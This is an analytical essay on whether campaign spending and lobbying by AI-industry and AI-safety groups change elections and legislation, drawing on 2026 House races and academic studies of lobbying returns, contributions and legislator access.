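Leading the Future looks better by the same measure. It made three bets in the table, and about 60 percent of the money went to defeating Bores, who lost. But both groups' scores depend mostly on that one election, in which they were on opposite sides. If Bores had gained a little over 4 points on Lasher, Public First would have scored very well and Leading the Future very badly.

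The list also leaves out most of the safe seats where either network spent money. Including them would raise both success rates but provide no more evidence about whether the money worked.

Colorado's 8th District is the most encouraging case for a safety donor, but the evidence for an effect is still thin. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent in the general election. At $250 per vote of margin, the lower of the two credible estimates for a close House race, that would have added 2,400 votes to Rutinel's margin over the incumbent. If Rutinel won by less than that, the money may have decided the seat. Larsen's super PAC had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. The value of that money is harder to estimate because it mattered only if Rutinel would otherwise have lost the nomination to someone less helpful on AI.

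It is better to judge these groups by what they knew when they spent the money. A donor can check whether independent forecasters rated the race a toss-up, whether the candidates really differed on AI, and how much money others had already put in. Forecasters rated the Bores race a toss-up, and the candidates arguably differed on AI, but by June the race clearly had too much other money in it. It might have passed all three tests on the day Bores launched his campaign, before either network had spent millions.

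### Do voters punish AI money?

If voters dislike AI companies enough, the companies' support could lose a candidate votes. The AI networks behaved as though they feared this. Sledge reports that they cut back sharply on congressional races after the primaries, as anger grew over data centers and jobs. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future still had plenty of money, so a lack of cash can't explain why it cut back.

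Voters did reject AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future had spent more on that race than on any other competitive general election.

None of this evidence separates a backlash against the money from other causes. A voter can oppose a nearby data center without knowing or caring who paid for a television ad. Republicans lost Senate races in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million, and in Kansas, where AI groups spent $81,000. The Kansas sum is too small to have helped or hurt much, so something else must have hurt Republicans there, and it probably hurt them in South Carolina too. A proper test would measure whether candidates with AI money fell further short of expectations than similar candidates without it.

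Opposition campaigns can make the money an issue, though. In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of tech workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, then spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost. The opposing spending was also larger than the original spending in the Bores race, so a network that spends openly on AI now has to expect some of its spending to help its opponents raise money.

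Safety groups face the same risk. Transformer reports that Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that hard money may attract less negative attention. A $3,500 check is less conspicuous than a super PAC's ad campaign. But federal filings list the employers of people who give a candidate more than $200, so a rival can add up the checks from Anthropic employees, as Transformer did.

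## What lobbying buys: evidence from records of lobbying and policy

A donor who finds elections too expensive can instead help pay to lobby the winners. Organized interests already spend most of their political money on lobbying. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, put interest groups' spending on federal lobbying at $3.5 billion in 2012, nearly five times what their political committees put into campaigns in a year. This money pays the lobbyists, not the officials they meet, so what it buys depends on what lobbyists do for those officials. Researchers have three main explanations of what lobbyists do.

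### Whom a group should lobby

In exchange theories, a lobbyist arranges a trade, typically campaign contributions for votes. A group buying votes should look for undecided legislators, because paying for a vote it already has would waste money. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, point out several problems with this account. Nobody can enforce the deal, so either side can back out. Groups give mostly to legislators who already agree with them. The prices also look far too low. In a careful study of farm bills, Thomas Stratmann's results implied that farm groups could gain a vote with an extra $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

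In persuasion theories, the lobbyist offers information, such as a forecast of how a bill would affect jobs in the legislator's district. The lobbyist wants a particular outcome, so the legislator has to decide how much to believe. The best targets are again the undecided, along with allies the other side might win over. But lobbyists spend much of their time with firm allies, who don't need persuading, and legislators can also get information from their staff, colleagues, party leaders and constituents.

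In Hall and Deardorff's own theory, legislators care about many issues and have too few staff to work on them all, while a lobbyist specializes in a few. The lobbyist therefore helps legislators who already agree by supplying research, draft text and news about who will oppose a bill, which Hall and Deardorff call a "legislative subsidy." Suppose a senator favors safety testing for AI models but has only one aide for technology and four other subjects. A group that drafts an amendment and counts the likely votes makes it much easier for the senator to act. Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant because the legislator still has to contribute work, such as offering the amendment and winning over colleagues. If the group instead does something the office would have done anyway, such as writing a speech, much of the time saved may go to the senator's other priorities.

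On this account, a group should lobby its strongest allies, especially committee leaders and others who can move a bill, and ignore its opponents. The theory also explains how groups with nothing to offer a campaign get meetings. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (Furnas, LaPira and Brock, 2025) counted about 34,000 organizations that lobbied between 1998 and 2018 without contributing through a PAC, a committee that gives to campaigns on an organization's behalf. Only 3,427 organizations, 9 percent of those that lobbied, did both, but organizations with PACs accounted for about 75 percent of the lobbying money. The count leaves out personal donations by executives, employees and lobbyists, so the real overlap is larger. Most groups evidently lobby without a PAC, though contributions may still make access easier.

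Surveys and spending records don't settle which theory is right, and the theories are hard to test against each other because disclosure reports don't name the legislators a lobbyist contacted. According to de Figueiredo and Richter, groups lobby both allies and legislators in the middle, which suggests that lobbying involves some persuasion as well as subsidy. If the subsidy theory is even partly right, lobbying and elections complement each other, because a gift for lobbying should do more when a capable ally already sits on the relevant committee.

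### Earmarks and tax breaks

John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman found this pattern in the best-known study of earmarks, which covered universities from 1997 to 1999. An earmark is money that Congress directs to a named recipient, and it is one of the few results of lobbying that researchers can measure in dollars. Simply comparing how much universities lobbied with the earmarks they received would mislead, because universities that expect an earmark have more reason to lobby for one.

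They therefore used an instrumental variable, the overhead rate that each university may charge on research grants. This rate affects how much universities spend on lobbying, but they negotiate it with government agencies, not with the legislators who write earmarks. Lobbying had a significant effect on earmarks when the university's legislator sat on an appropriations committee, which decides how Congress spends money. It had no detectable effect for other universities.

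Later studies of local governments disagree. Rebecca Goldstein and Hye Young You used direct flights to Washington as their instrument, since these make it easier for city officials to lobby there. They found that 10 percent more lobbying brought 10 percent more earmark money. The average city spent about $20,000 on lobbying and received about $1 million, so an extra $2,000 would have brought in about $100,000. But direct flights might also make legislators more familiar with a city, which could bring it earmarks even without lobbying. *The Returns to Lobbying* instead used housing prices, because local governments that expected to lose property tax revenue lobbied more. It found no overall effect on earmarks, though lobbying increased the amount among governments that received one. A return of $50 per dollar spent is therefore possible but far from established.

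Companies also lobby to lower their taxes. Brian Richter and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time and found that lobbying in one year was associated with a lower effective tax rate in the next. Other changes within a firm could still explain the link. For example, a firm expanding into a tax-favored industry might lobby more and also qualify for more tax credits.

A 2004 law temporarily cut the tax on profits that American companies brought home from abroad. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz compared the tax savings of companies that lobbied for the change with what those companies had spent on lobbying, and found a return of 22,000 percent, or $220 for every dollar.

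This calculation attributes the entire tax break to lobbying, although the break might have passed anyway. If lobbying raised the chance of passage by 1 percentage point, the expected return was $2.20 per dollar. The case also became famous because the lobbying succeeded, and an average return over many campaigns would have to include the failures.

Economists have long been suspicious of returns like these. If a dollar spent on influence reliably brought in hundreds, companies would spend far more until the return fell. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) gives the example of the American farm lobby, which gave less than $3.7 million to campaigns in the 2000 cycle and received $22 billion in subsidies. Counting only contributions, the return was about $6,000 per dollar. But legislators also wanted the votes of about 4 million people connected to farming. If each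 vote is worth $400 to a politician, the lobby's total support was worth about $1.6 billion, and the return falls to $13.70 per dollar. An advocacy group that spends as much as the farm lobby but lacks its voters is therefore unlikely to get the same results.

### When the senator leaves

Clients pay lobbyists partly for their personal connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 percent and stayed lower for a long time. The drop was larger for more senior senators. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyist knew about policy, so the lost revenue is a good measure of what the connection was worth to clients.

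The 24 percent of revenue attributed to a connection doesn't measure the connection's effect on policy, since clients may overpay for access that changes nothing. Some of the other 76 percent may pay for other connections rather than expertise, because most lobbyists know more than one person in Congress. De Figueiredo and Richter describe work by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues that found evidence that connections and expertise both matter. Lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they know to new committees, even when the subject is quite different, but specialists are better at reaching politicians of the other party.

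Public records also miss some of the people who have these connections. In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020) found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when former congressional officials joined without registering as lobbyists. Donors and researchers who rely on these records therefore can't see everyone who is working on a bill.

### Following 538 energy policies

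AI safety donors care about whether lobbying changes the chance that a policy becomes law, which is harder to measure than revenue, earmarks or tax rates. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated this effect for 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. Kang counts each part of a bill that deals with one issue, such as a tax credit for solar power, as a policy. Only 45 became law, and more than 70 percent never got out of committee.

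Congress enacted 14 percent of the policies that both supporters and opponents lobbied on, but only 8 percent of those that supporters alone lobbied on. This is more likely because opponents save their effort for proposals with a real chance of passing than because opposition helps a proposal pass.

To deal with this, Kang modeled lobbying as a contest among four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. Each coalition decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, taking into account what the policy is worth to it and what the others will do. Kang then searched for the values that best reproduced which policies passed, who lobbied on them and how much each coalition spent in total. The model's central formula is:

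*Chance of enactment = (initial chance + support) ÷ (1 + support + opposition)*

The initial chance is the policy's chance with no lobbying. Support and opposition are small numbers that grow with the money spent on each side, but much more slowly than the spending.

On average, all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of enactment by 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415. The table shows what a single coalition could achieve if nobody else lobbied. Kang calculated two of the columns for extreme cases, where lobbying has the most effect. The other two columns apply the same formula to a policy with an 8.4 percent chance of enactment, which is the share of policies that became law.

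| Spending | Support, initial chance 0% | Opposition, initial chance 100% | Support, initial chance 8.4% | Opposition, initial chance 8.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +0.005 points | −0.120 | +0.005 | −0.010 |
| $66,000 | +0.017 | −0.399 | +0.015 | −0.034 |
| $3 million | +0.050 | −1.191 | +0.046 | −0.100 |

*Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, a summary for general readers (Kang, 2015), reports that changing a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points costs $3 million or more. That figure applies only to opposing a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass. For a typical proposal, the same money changes the chance by 0.1 percentage points or less.

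These estimates depend heavily on the model. When Kang changed its assumptions one at a time, the average effect ranged from 0.01 to 0.34 points. Bombardini and Trebbi think that such a weak effect, combined with such valuable policies, may mean the model is wrong somewhere. The model also covers only policies already in a bill, so it leaves out lobbying that gets an idea into a bill or keeps it out of every bill.

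### What 0.05 points is worth

Even so, Kang estimates that the energy coalitions earned an average return of between 137 and 152 percent on their lobbying after costs, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition.

Suppose a coalition spends $300,000 on a provision, about what the coal coalition spent per policy, and raises its chance of passing by 0.05 points. If the provision is worth $20 million, the expected gain is:

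*0.0005 × $20,000,000 = $10,000*

The coalition has lost $290,000. If the provision is worth $2 billion, the same change in probability is worth $1 million, more than three times the cost. The coalition breaks even if the provision is worth $600 million.

A donor can use the same calculation and value the provision as they would an election win, but has to allow for diminishing returns. In Kang's model, support rises with spending raised to the power 0.29, so another dollar from a group that is already lobbying adds only 29 percent as much support as its average dollar. This raises the break-even value to about $2 billion.

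At that rate, adding $3,500 to the $300,000 raises the provision's chance by about 1 in 600,000. The earlier estimates for the same gift to an election were between 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 430. For the lobbying gift to match the election gift, the provision would have to be worth about 140 to 1,400 times as much as the House seat. It could be worth that much, because a provision that passes becomes national law, while a House member has only one of 435 votes in one chamber. If the true effect of lobbying is near the top of Kang's range, the provision would need to be worth only 20 to 200 times as much as the seat.

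The comparison is very rough because it applies estimates from energy companies to AI and assumes that $3,500 buys slightly more of what the group already does. A small gift could achieve far more per dollar than average if it lets a group hire its first lobbyist or finish a draft before a committee votes, but it could achieve nothing if the group already has enough staff.

### Ninety-eight issues and the advantage of standing still

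Frank Baumgartner and colleagues chose 98 issues before Congress at random, interviewed people on every side and followed each issue for up to four years. De Figueiredo and Richter report that the project covered nearly 2,200 advocates and call it perhaps the most comprehensive academic study of lobbying's effects. Policy was usually very stable, but when it changed, it tended to change a lot.

Across the whole sample, a group's resources had no significant correlation with getting what it wanted. One reason is that the two sides usually had about equal resources. Each side tended to include companies, citizen groups and government officials, so a poor group often had rich allies. In the less common cases where one side had far more resources, it tended to win. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that spending more is useless, because it comes mostly from contests between evenly matched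 sides.

Support from senior officials, such as congressional leaders or the president, mattered more than money. This fits the subsidy theory, although officials may also prefer to join a side that is already winning.

The most consistent finding was that defenders of the status quo usually got what they wanted. Kang lists the reasons Baumgartner and colleagues give for this. Officials have limited attention, so most proposals get none. Supporters have to win at every stage, from committee to the president's signature, so opponents can block a proposal by winning once. Opponents can also easily argue that nobody knows what a new law will do.

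The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether persistence helps. Baumgartner and colleagues found that advocates were more likely to have succeeded after four years than after two. But of the 493 energy policies that failed in Kang's data, only two became law in the next four years. Both concerned oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. Only opponents had lobbied on them in 2007 and 2008. Part of the conflict may come from what each study counted, since an issue can stay under debate after a particular proposal fails. The oil spill measures suggest that an accident could do more to change AI policy than years of lobbying. Having a good proposal ready might then be valuable, but two cases are very little evidence.

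### Private profits and public rules

The rules an AI safety group seeks would benefit almost everyone, including people who gave it nothing, so most of them will leave the lobbying to someone else. A company that would keep the subsidy it lobbies for, or that expects a rule to cost it $100 million, has an obvious reason to pay for lobbyists. As a result, business spends far more on lobbying than issue groups do. De Figueiredo and Richter report that companies and trade associations account for over 84 percent of federal lobbying expenditure, while membership groups devoted to an issue or ideology account for 2 percent. In the two years Kang studied, the energy sector spent $608 million on lobbying and environmental groups spent $35 million.

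According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, a Nature Climate Change study found that lobbying on the 2009 climate bill was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose from the bill than from firms that expected to gain. Developers who expect to pay for AI safety rules are in a similar position to the firms that expected to lose. But as in many of Baumgartner's cases, the industry isn't all on one side. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, so a company may spend money in support of a safety group's position on one bill and against it on the next.

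A richer opponent doesn't necessarily make a donor's dollar less effective. In Kang's formula, $3 million of opposition lowers a proposal's chance of passing but hardly changes how much the next dollar of support adds. Provoking a response is a bigger risk for the donor. If a $100,000 campaign leads a company to spend an extra $1 million on opposition, the campaign may have done harm.

Returns to companies are also a poor guide to the value of public-interest lobbying because a company's gain can be someone else's loss. The $220 that companies gained per dollar of lobbying for the 2004 tax break was money that the government didn't collect. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a model by Federico Huneeus and In Song Kim in which corporate lobbying lowers American productivity by 22 percent, mainly by steering resources toward less productive firms, though that very large estimate depends on many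 assumptions. A donor to an AI safety group therefore has to directly estimate the social value of the rule the group is lobbying for, including the chance that a badly designed rule does harm.

A safety group can offer expertise. Hall and Deardorff cite Jeffrey Berry's finding that citizen groups have a reputation with legislators for accurate research, and that the press treats their reports more favorably than those from companies. A group that understands AI evaluations could be useful to an overworked congressional office even if it has no voters or campaign money. But AI companies can offer the same kind of help, and they know more about their own systems.

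### Blocking a bill or passing one

The status quo's high success rate doesn't show that blocking a bill is a better investment than promoting one. A high win rate can coexist with a low return, as it can for a super PAC that supports safe incumbents. Suppose a bill has to clear four stages and has an even chance at each, so its overall chance is 1 in 16. Lobbying that raises its chance at one stage from 50 to 60 percent adds 1.25 percentage points to its overall chance, and lobbying that lowers it from 50 to 40 percent subtracts the same amount. The opponents will nearly always win, even though their money has no more effect on the bill's chance than the supporters' money does.

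Some evidence suggests that opposition is more effective than support. Besides the climate study, Rodney Ludema, Anna Maria Mayda and Prachi Mishra studied 1,400 bills to suspend tariffs and found that opponents' lobbying had a larger effect than supporters'. Kang's main estimates also show this, but the difference disappears when the model uses a different formula. Even in the main version, opposition has only about twice the effect of support on a typical policy, because such a policy is already unlikely to pass and opponents can't lower its chances much.

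The advantage is much larger when a harmful bill is likely to pass. In Kang's main model, spending $3 million against a bill with an even chance of passing lowers that chance by 0.6 percentage points. Spending the same amount for a bill with a 5 percent chance raises it by less than 0.05 points. For an AI safety group, the first bill might be a federal law to override state AI rules, which Leading the Future supports, and the second might be a new national requirement for safety testing. If both bills mattered equally, the group would do about 12 times as much good by spending the money against the first. A donor who doubts Kang's main model should use a much smaller ratio, but should still check how likely a threat is before paying to stop it.

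It is also harder to tell whether a group that blocks bills deserves its funding. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that successful blocking leaves the law unchanged, so its effect doesn't appear in the data. A group can claim credit for every bill that failed, although most bills fail anyway. A donor could ask which bills had a committee vote scheduled or a powerful sponsor before the group got involved, and what changed afterward.

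### Getting a provision into someone else's bill

For a group that wants to pass a policy, it matters which bill contains it. Only 5 of the 445 energy bills in Kang's data became law, about 1 percent. But 8 percent of the policies in them did, because legislators moved provisions from failing bills to bills that were likely to pass. Of the 440 bills that failed, 87 contained a policy that later became law in another bill. For example, an extension of the solar energy tax credit was in an energy bill that failed, and Congress then added it to the 2008 law that rescued the financial industry.

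A donor who judged the solar lobbyists by the fate of the energy bill would have wrongly concluded that they had failed. Donors could easily make the same mistake with AI legislation. For example, a requirement to report safety incidents might fail as part of a comprehensive AI bill and later pass inside a defense or spending bill. Groups that can offer a short, finished provision to whichever committee has room for it may therefore be more useful than groups that follow one bill closely.

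Narrow provisions may also attract less opposition. A 1996 review by Jan Potters and Randolph Sloof found that lobbying works better on bills with a narrow focus and low public visibility. Researchers have mostly studied large, controversial issues, so there is less direct evidence about small ones. A narrow provision also usually does less good than a comprehensive law. If it does a tenth as much good, the same spending has to raise its chance of passing by ten times as many percentage points to be equally valuable.

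## What contributions and advocacy campaigns change in legislators' behaviour

Some studies of lobbying report returns so high that it is hard to see why companies don't spend far more. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock raised the same puzzle about campaign contributions, asking why there is so little money in politics if money buys policy. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated the question by comparing the roughly $3 billion that candidates, parties and organizations raised for the 2000 elections with the $2 trillion that the federal government spent that year.

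Their most striking example is sugar. Thomas Stratmann estimated that $3,000 from the sugar industry was almost certain to secure a House member's vote. By his estimate, the sugar subsidy would have lost a 1985 vote by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions. It won by 267 to 146. The industry had given $192,000, and the policy was worth more than $5 billion to it over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar it gave.

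If such returns were widely available, other industries would spend heavily to get them. Yet 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC. The average PAC gift to a candidate was $1,700, and only 4 percent of these gifts were at or near the $10,000 limit. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most political giving is a kind of consumption, like a donation to public radio, and that people give because they care about politics and like taking part. The average individual gave about $115, too little for anyone to expect a favor in return.

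This explains well why the total is small, but it is less informative about what a contribution does, because people who give for satisfaction aren't testing whether their contributions work.

### Thirty-six studies of how members vote

Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed 36 studies of whether contributions change members' votes in Congress. A typical study tests whether members who got more money from an industry voted for its position more often, after adjusting for factors such as party. In about three out of four tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

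One success in four is far more than chance would produce. If contributions did nothing and the studies were unbiased, only about one test in 40 would show a significant effect in the expected direction. Weschle reports that Stratmann pooled the same studies in a 2005 meta-analysis and rejected the hypothesis that contributions have no effect. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* reports that another reanalysis that year also found evidence of a relationship.

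Averaging hundreds of tests gives a precise estimate and makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't remove a bias that most of the studies share. Groups give to legislators who already agree with them. A member from a district full of sugar growers will receive sugar money and vote for sugar subsidies, but would vote the same way without the money.

Ansolabehere and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the bias is large. They used scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group that rates House members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. After adjusting for party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from unions with a score 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points. When the researchers compared each member's scores across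 years, which removes the effect of lasting beliefs, the effect of money disappeared.

That method could also miss real influence. The Chamber's score averages 12 to 20 votes on different subjects, while a donor may need a member's help on only one of them. Weschle adds that the influence of groups on opposite sides of an issue may cancel out, and that studies of final votes miss favors done in committee.

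Dwyer and Stratmann (2023), in *Effect of Campaign Contributions on Legislator Behavior*, avoided the averaging problem by studying one industry. In 1996 the House voted to cut protections for dairy farmers, then voted to restore them before the cut took effect. The study also compares members with themselves over time, and its results support the hypothesis that shifts in contributions from farmers, milk processors and grocers caused the reversal. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) covers broader subjects, including health care and immigration, and estimates that lobbying has a modest effect on votes.

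The dairy result and the Chamber scores are compatible if contributions matter mainly on narrow questions, where a member's party, past record and voters don't already determine the vote. Many members of Congress may still be free of those constraints on AI safety testing, but fewer will be if the parties take opposing sides on it.

### Eight meetings out of 64

A contribution could also buy access to a legislator. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes a 2013 experiment that tested this. CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical, emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, to request meetings with about a dozen of its supporters in each district. All of these supporters had given to political campaigns. A randomly chosen third of the emails described them as local campaign donors,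 and the rest described them as local constituents.

The table shows how senior a person each group got to meet.

| Most senior person at the meeting | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but it made a large difference to who came. The percentages in the second row are 8 of 64 offices and 3 of 127. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, though with so few meetings the true effect could be much smaller or larger than fivefold.

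The emails included no names or amounts and didn't claim that anyone had given to that member. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman emphasize that the donors weren't wealthy people whom the offices already knew. They expect large donors to get access much more easily, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Staff may also have taken the word "donor" as a sign that the visitors were unusually committed or well informed, rather than as a hint of future contributions.

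The experiment measured access and can't show whether access changed policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and the House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on support.

Weschle's review also covers two newer studies. One found that contributions were associated with a 30-point rise in requests for access to a legislator, and strongly associated with getting that access. The other found that members who received money from a company or its employees were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to do legislative work on bills the company was lobbying on. This second finding is weaker evidence of causation than the CREDO experiment, because a company might have given to members who were already interested in its bills, but it concerns a more useful outcome.

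### Lobbyists, staffers and constituents

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments on whether lobbyists influence legislators once they have their attention. The experiments used real lobbyists in two state legislatures, and none found an effect.

The most informative experiment took place in a southern state in 2016. A disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed randomly chosen members, face to face, on some of 16 bills to help veterans. Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills on which they were assigned a briefing from the veteran, compared with 16.3 percent of the bills in the control group. A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other members, who cosponsored 26.7 percent.

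Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators listen to such information but are wary when it comes from a lobbyist. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because the staffer by chance got more of the popular bills. Correcting for this cuts the staffer's estimated gain from about 10 points to 4 (standard error 3.1) and puts the veteran's effect at a loss of 1.2 points (standard error 2.1). So the staffer may have had no effect, and the veteran could have raised support by almost 3 points. The best support for the conclusion is an experiment with the same staffer the previous year, which found that briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

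The other three experiments were in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet support for education funding. Almost none did, whether or not they received the lobbyist's research. In the last experiment nobody in either group tweeted. This is decent evidence that emailing a fact sheet and asking for a tweet is a waste of time, but it is weak evidence about lobbying in general.

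In three other experiments, learning what voters wanted changed how state legislators voted. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan found that an email campaign by a bill's supporters substantially increased legislators' support for it. Bergan and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents had the same effect in Michigan. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote the way their districts wanted.

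The most obvious reason for the different results is who delivered the message. A lobbyist would say in a fact sheet that a program is useful whether or not it was, but a constituent's call gives a legislator a little evidence about the next election. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Alan Yan that directly compared calls from an interest group's employee with calls from constituents. The employee's calls did not help the group's bill, but there was some evidence that the constituents' calls did.

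The issue probably matters as well, since a few dozen calls can be most of what a legislator hears about an obscure bill but only a small fraction of what they hear about a famous one. Timing could also explain some of the failures. Camp and colleagues' lobbyists arrived after others had largely settled the text, which left little room for the help with drafting that Hall and Deardorff consider the main value of lobbying. The setting may matter too. Christian Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislative staff raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner.

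None of these explanations has had a proper test, because the experiments differ in several ways at once. They also measured different outcomes. Legislators in practice have to vote for one side or the other, so a small push can show up in their votes, whereas tweeting is optional and hardly any of them did it.

All of these results come from state legislatures. The same number of calls should achieve less in Congress, where members have more staff, hear from far more people and face more pressure from party leaders. The state results are still relevant to donors interested in AI rules, since New York and California have already passed AI safety laws.

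Another limitation of district polling is that it pushes legislators toward whatever voters think. If a group surveys a district and finds opposition to its bill, it has paid for evidence that could hurt it, though it can look at the results before deciding whom to send them to.

### Money that works without leaving the bank

Chamon and Kaplan (2013) offer another possible answer to Tullock's question in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. They argue that groups get much of their influence from money they could spend against a candidate but don't.

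Chamon and Kaplan's model has two candidates and one interest group that wants a favor, such as a subsidy, and doesn't care who wins. Voters dislike the favor, so promising it loses a candidate some votes, and campaign money wins votes back. In older models, the group offers each candidate a contribution in return for support. In their model, the group can also tell each candidate how much it will give the opponent if the candidate refuses.

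Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 for supporting the subsidy, and would give the weaker one $10,000 if the stronger one refused. Refusing costs the stronger candidate $2,000 and gives the rival $10,000, so the offer is as persuasive as a $12,000 gift. The group also threatens the weaker candidate that, if he or she refuses, it will raise the stronger one's gift from $2,000 to $10,000, a difference of $8,000.

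*$12,000 + $8,000 = $20,000 of influence for $2,000 spent*

The group can also use the same reserve to threaten many candidates at once, because it expects to spend none of it. Chamon and Kaplan apply this to the sugar industry in 1998, when 11 of its PACs had at least $10,000 left over. Together, those PACs could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House member who opposed them. Threats of that size in all 435 districts would total $48 million, 40 times what the industry's PACs gave in House races.

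The threat works only if few legislators defy it. The sugar PACs together had about $800,000 in reserve, enough to punish seven members at that rate. If 50 members had voted against the industry, most would have been safe. A legislator therefore has less to fear when they expect many others to vote the same way.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. The model predicts that groups seeking a favor will never fund both sides of a race, since the two gifts would partly cancel out. Older models predict roughly equal gifts to the two candidates in a close race. Among PACs that gave substantially to both parties, offsetting gifts to opposing candidates made up only 0.5 percent of the money in lopsided races and 7.4 percent in the closest. These PACs also gave more to sure winners than to candidates in close races, as the model predicts.

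Both patterns fit the model, but they could also arise without threats, because a company that simply wants access would back the likely winner and avoid annoying that person by funding the opponent. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their closest example is the tobacco industry, which cut the Democrats' share of its PAC money from 49 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 1998, after Democrats had backed laws and lawsuits against it. This shows that an industry punished a party, but not that any legislator changed course to avoid punishment.

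If the model is right, the studies of roll-call votes measured influence the wrong way. Two members may vote the same way because both fear the same group, even though only one received a contribution. A regression of their votes on their contributions would show no effect of money.

The model also predicts that removing limits on spending increases influence, even if spending doesn't rise. In 1998 a PAC could threaten a House member with at most $10,000, whereas a super PAC can now do so with $10 million.

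### Did crypto money frighten Congress?

People often argue that after Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, other members of Congress became friendlier to the crypto industry to avoid being next. Fairshake's election record can't settle this claim, because the claim is about deterrence. The $40 million spent on the Ohio race could have deterred other politicians without swaying a single voter there, as long as those politicians believed it had.

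Some of Fairshake's behavior looks like what Chamon and Kaplan would expect. Crypto groups spread similar sums over many safe seats in 2026, as an industry would if it rewarded safe incumbents for their support and kept a large reserve to use against the others. An industry that wanted to raise its win rate would also spend this way.

Better evidence would come from comparing members who faced re-election soon with similar members who had less to fear because they were retiring or had years left in a Senate term. If only the first group moved toward the crypto industry after 2024, that would be good evidence of fear. If both groups moved equally, the cause was probably something else, such as a new president who favored crypto or more voters who owned it. Checking whether the same members also became friendlier to banks and other financial firms would help too, because a shift on crypto alone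 is easier to attribute to crypto money.

Testimony can be unreliable. A lobbyist has good reason to say that Congress fears the industry, because that reputation is worth money. A legislator who lost a vote may find it convenient to blame colleagues' cowardice. Private accounts from staff who drafted a bill would be more convincing, particularly if they describe a specific change and when it happened.

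Brown's return to the Senate despite the industry's money offers another test. If fear was the main reason members of Congress supported the industry, some of them should now feel freer to vote against it. If they keep voting as before, either they believed in the policy or they credit Brown's win to a good year for Democrats.

Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores may also have influenced legislators outside Manhattan. State legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI safety law saw the industry spend heavily against Bores, who sponsored New York's law and lost. They also saw safety groups and their allies spend even more to support him. Which of these influenced them more is hard to tell. The number of AI safety bills that legislators in other states sponsor in 2027 would be some evidence, if adjusted for everything else that affects interest in AI.

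Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one interest group, so it doesn't cover a fight between the industry and the safety side. Its logic suggests a credible promise of defense can cancel a threat. A legislator who expects $1 million in attack ads and $1 million in replies has little reason to give in. The safety side could in principle protect many legislators with one reserve, just as the industry can threaten many with one.

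### What $3,500 buys, alone or pooled

A single gift is very unlikely to change how a member votes. The simplest analysis of the Chamber's scores, which probably exaggerates the effect of money, implies that $3,500 would change one in every 240 to 850 of a member's votes on the issues the Chamber follows. The better analysis implies no change.

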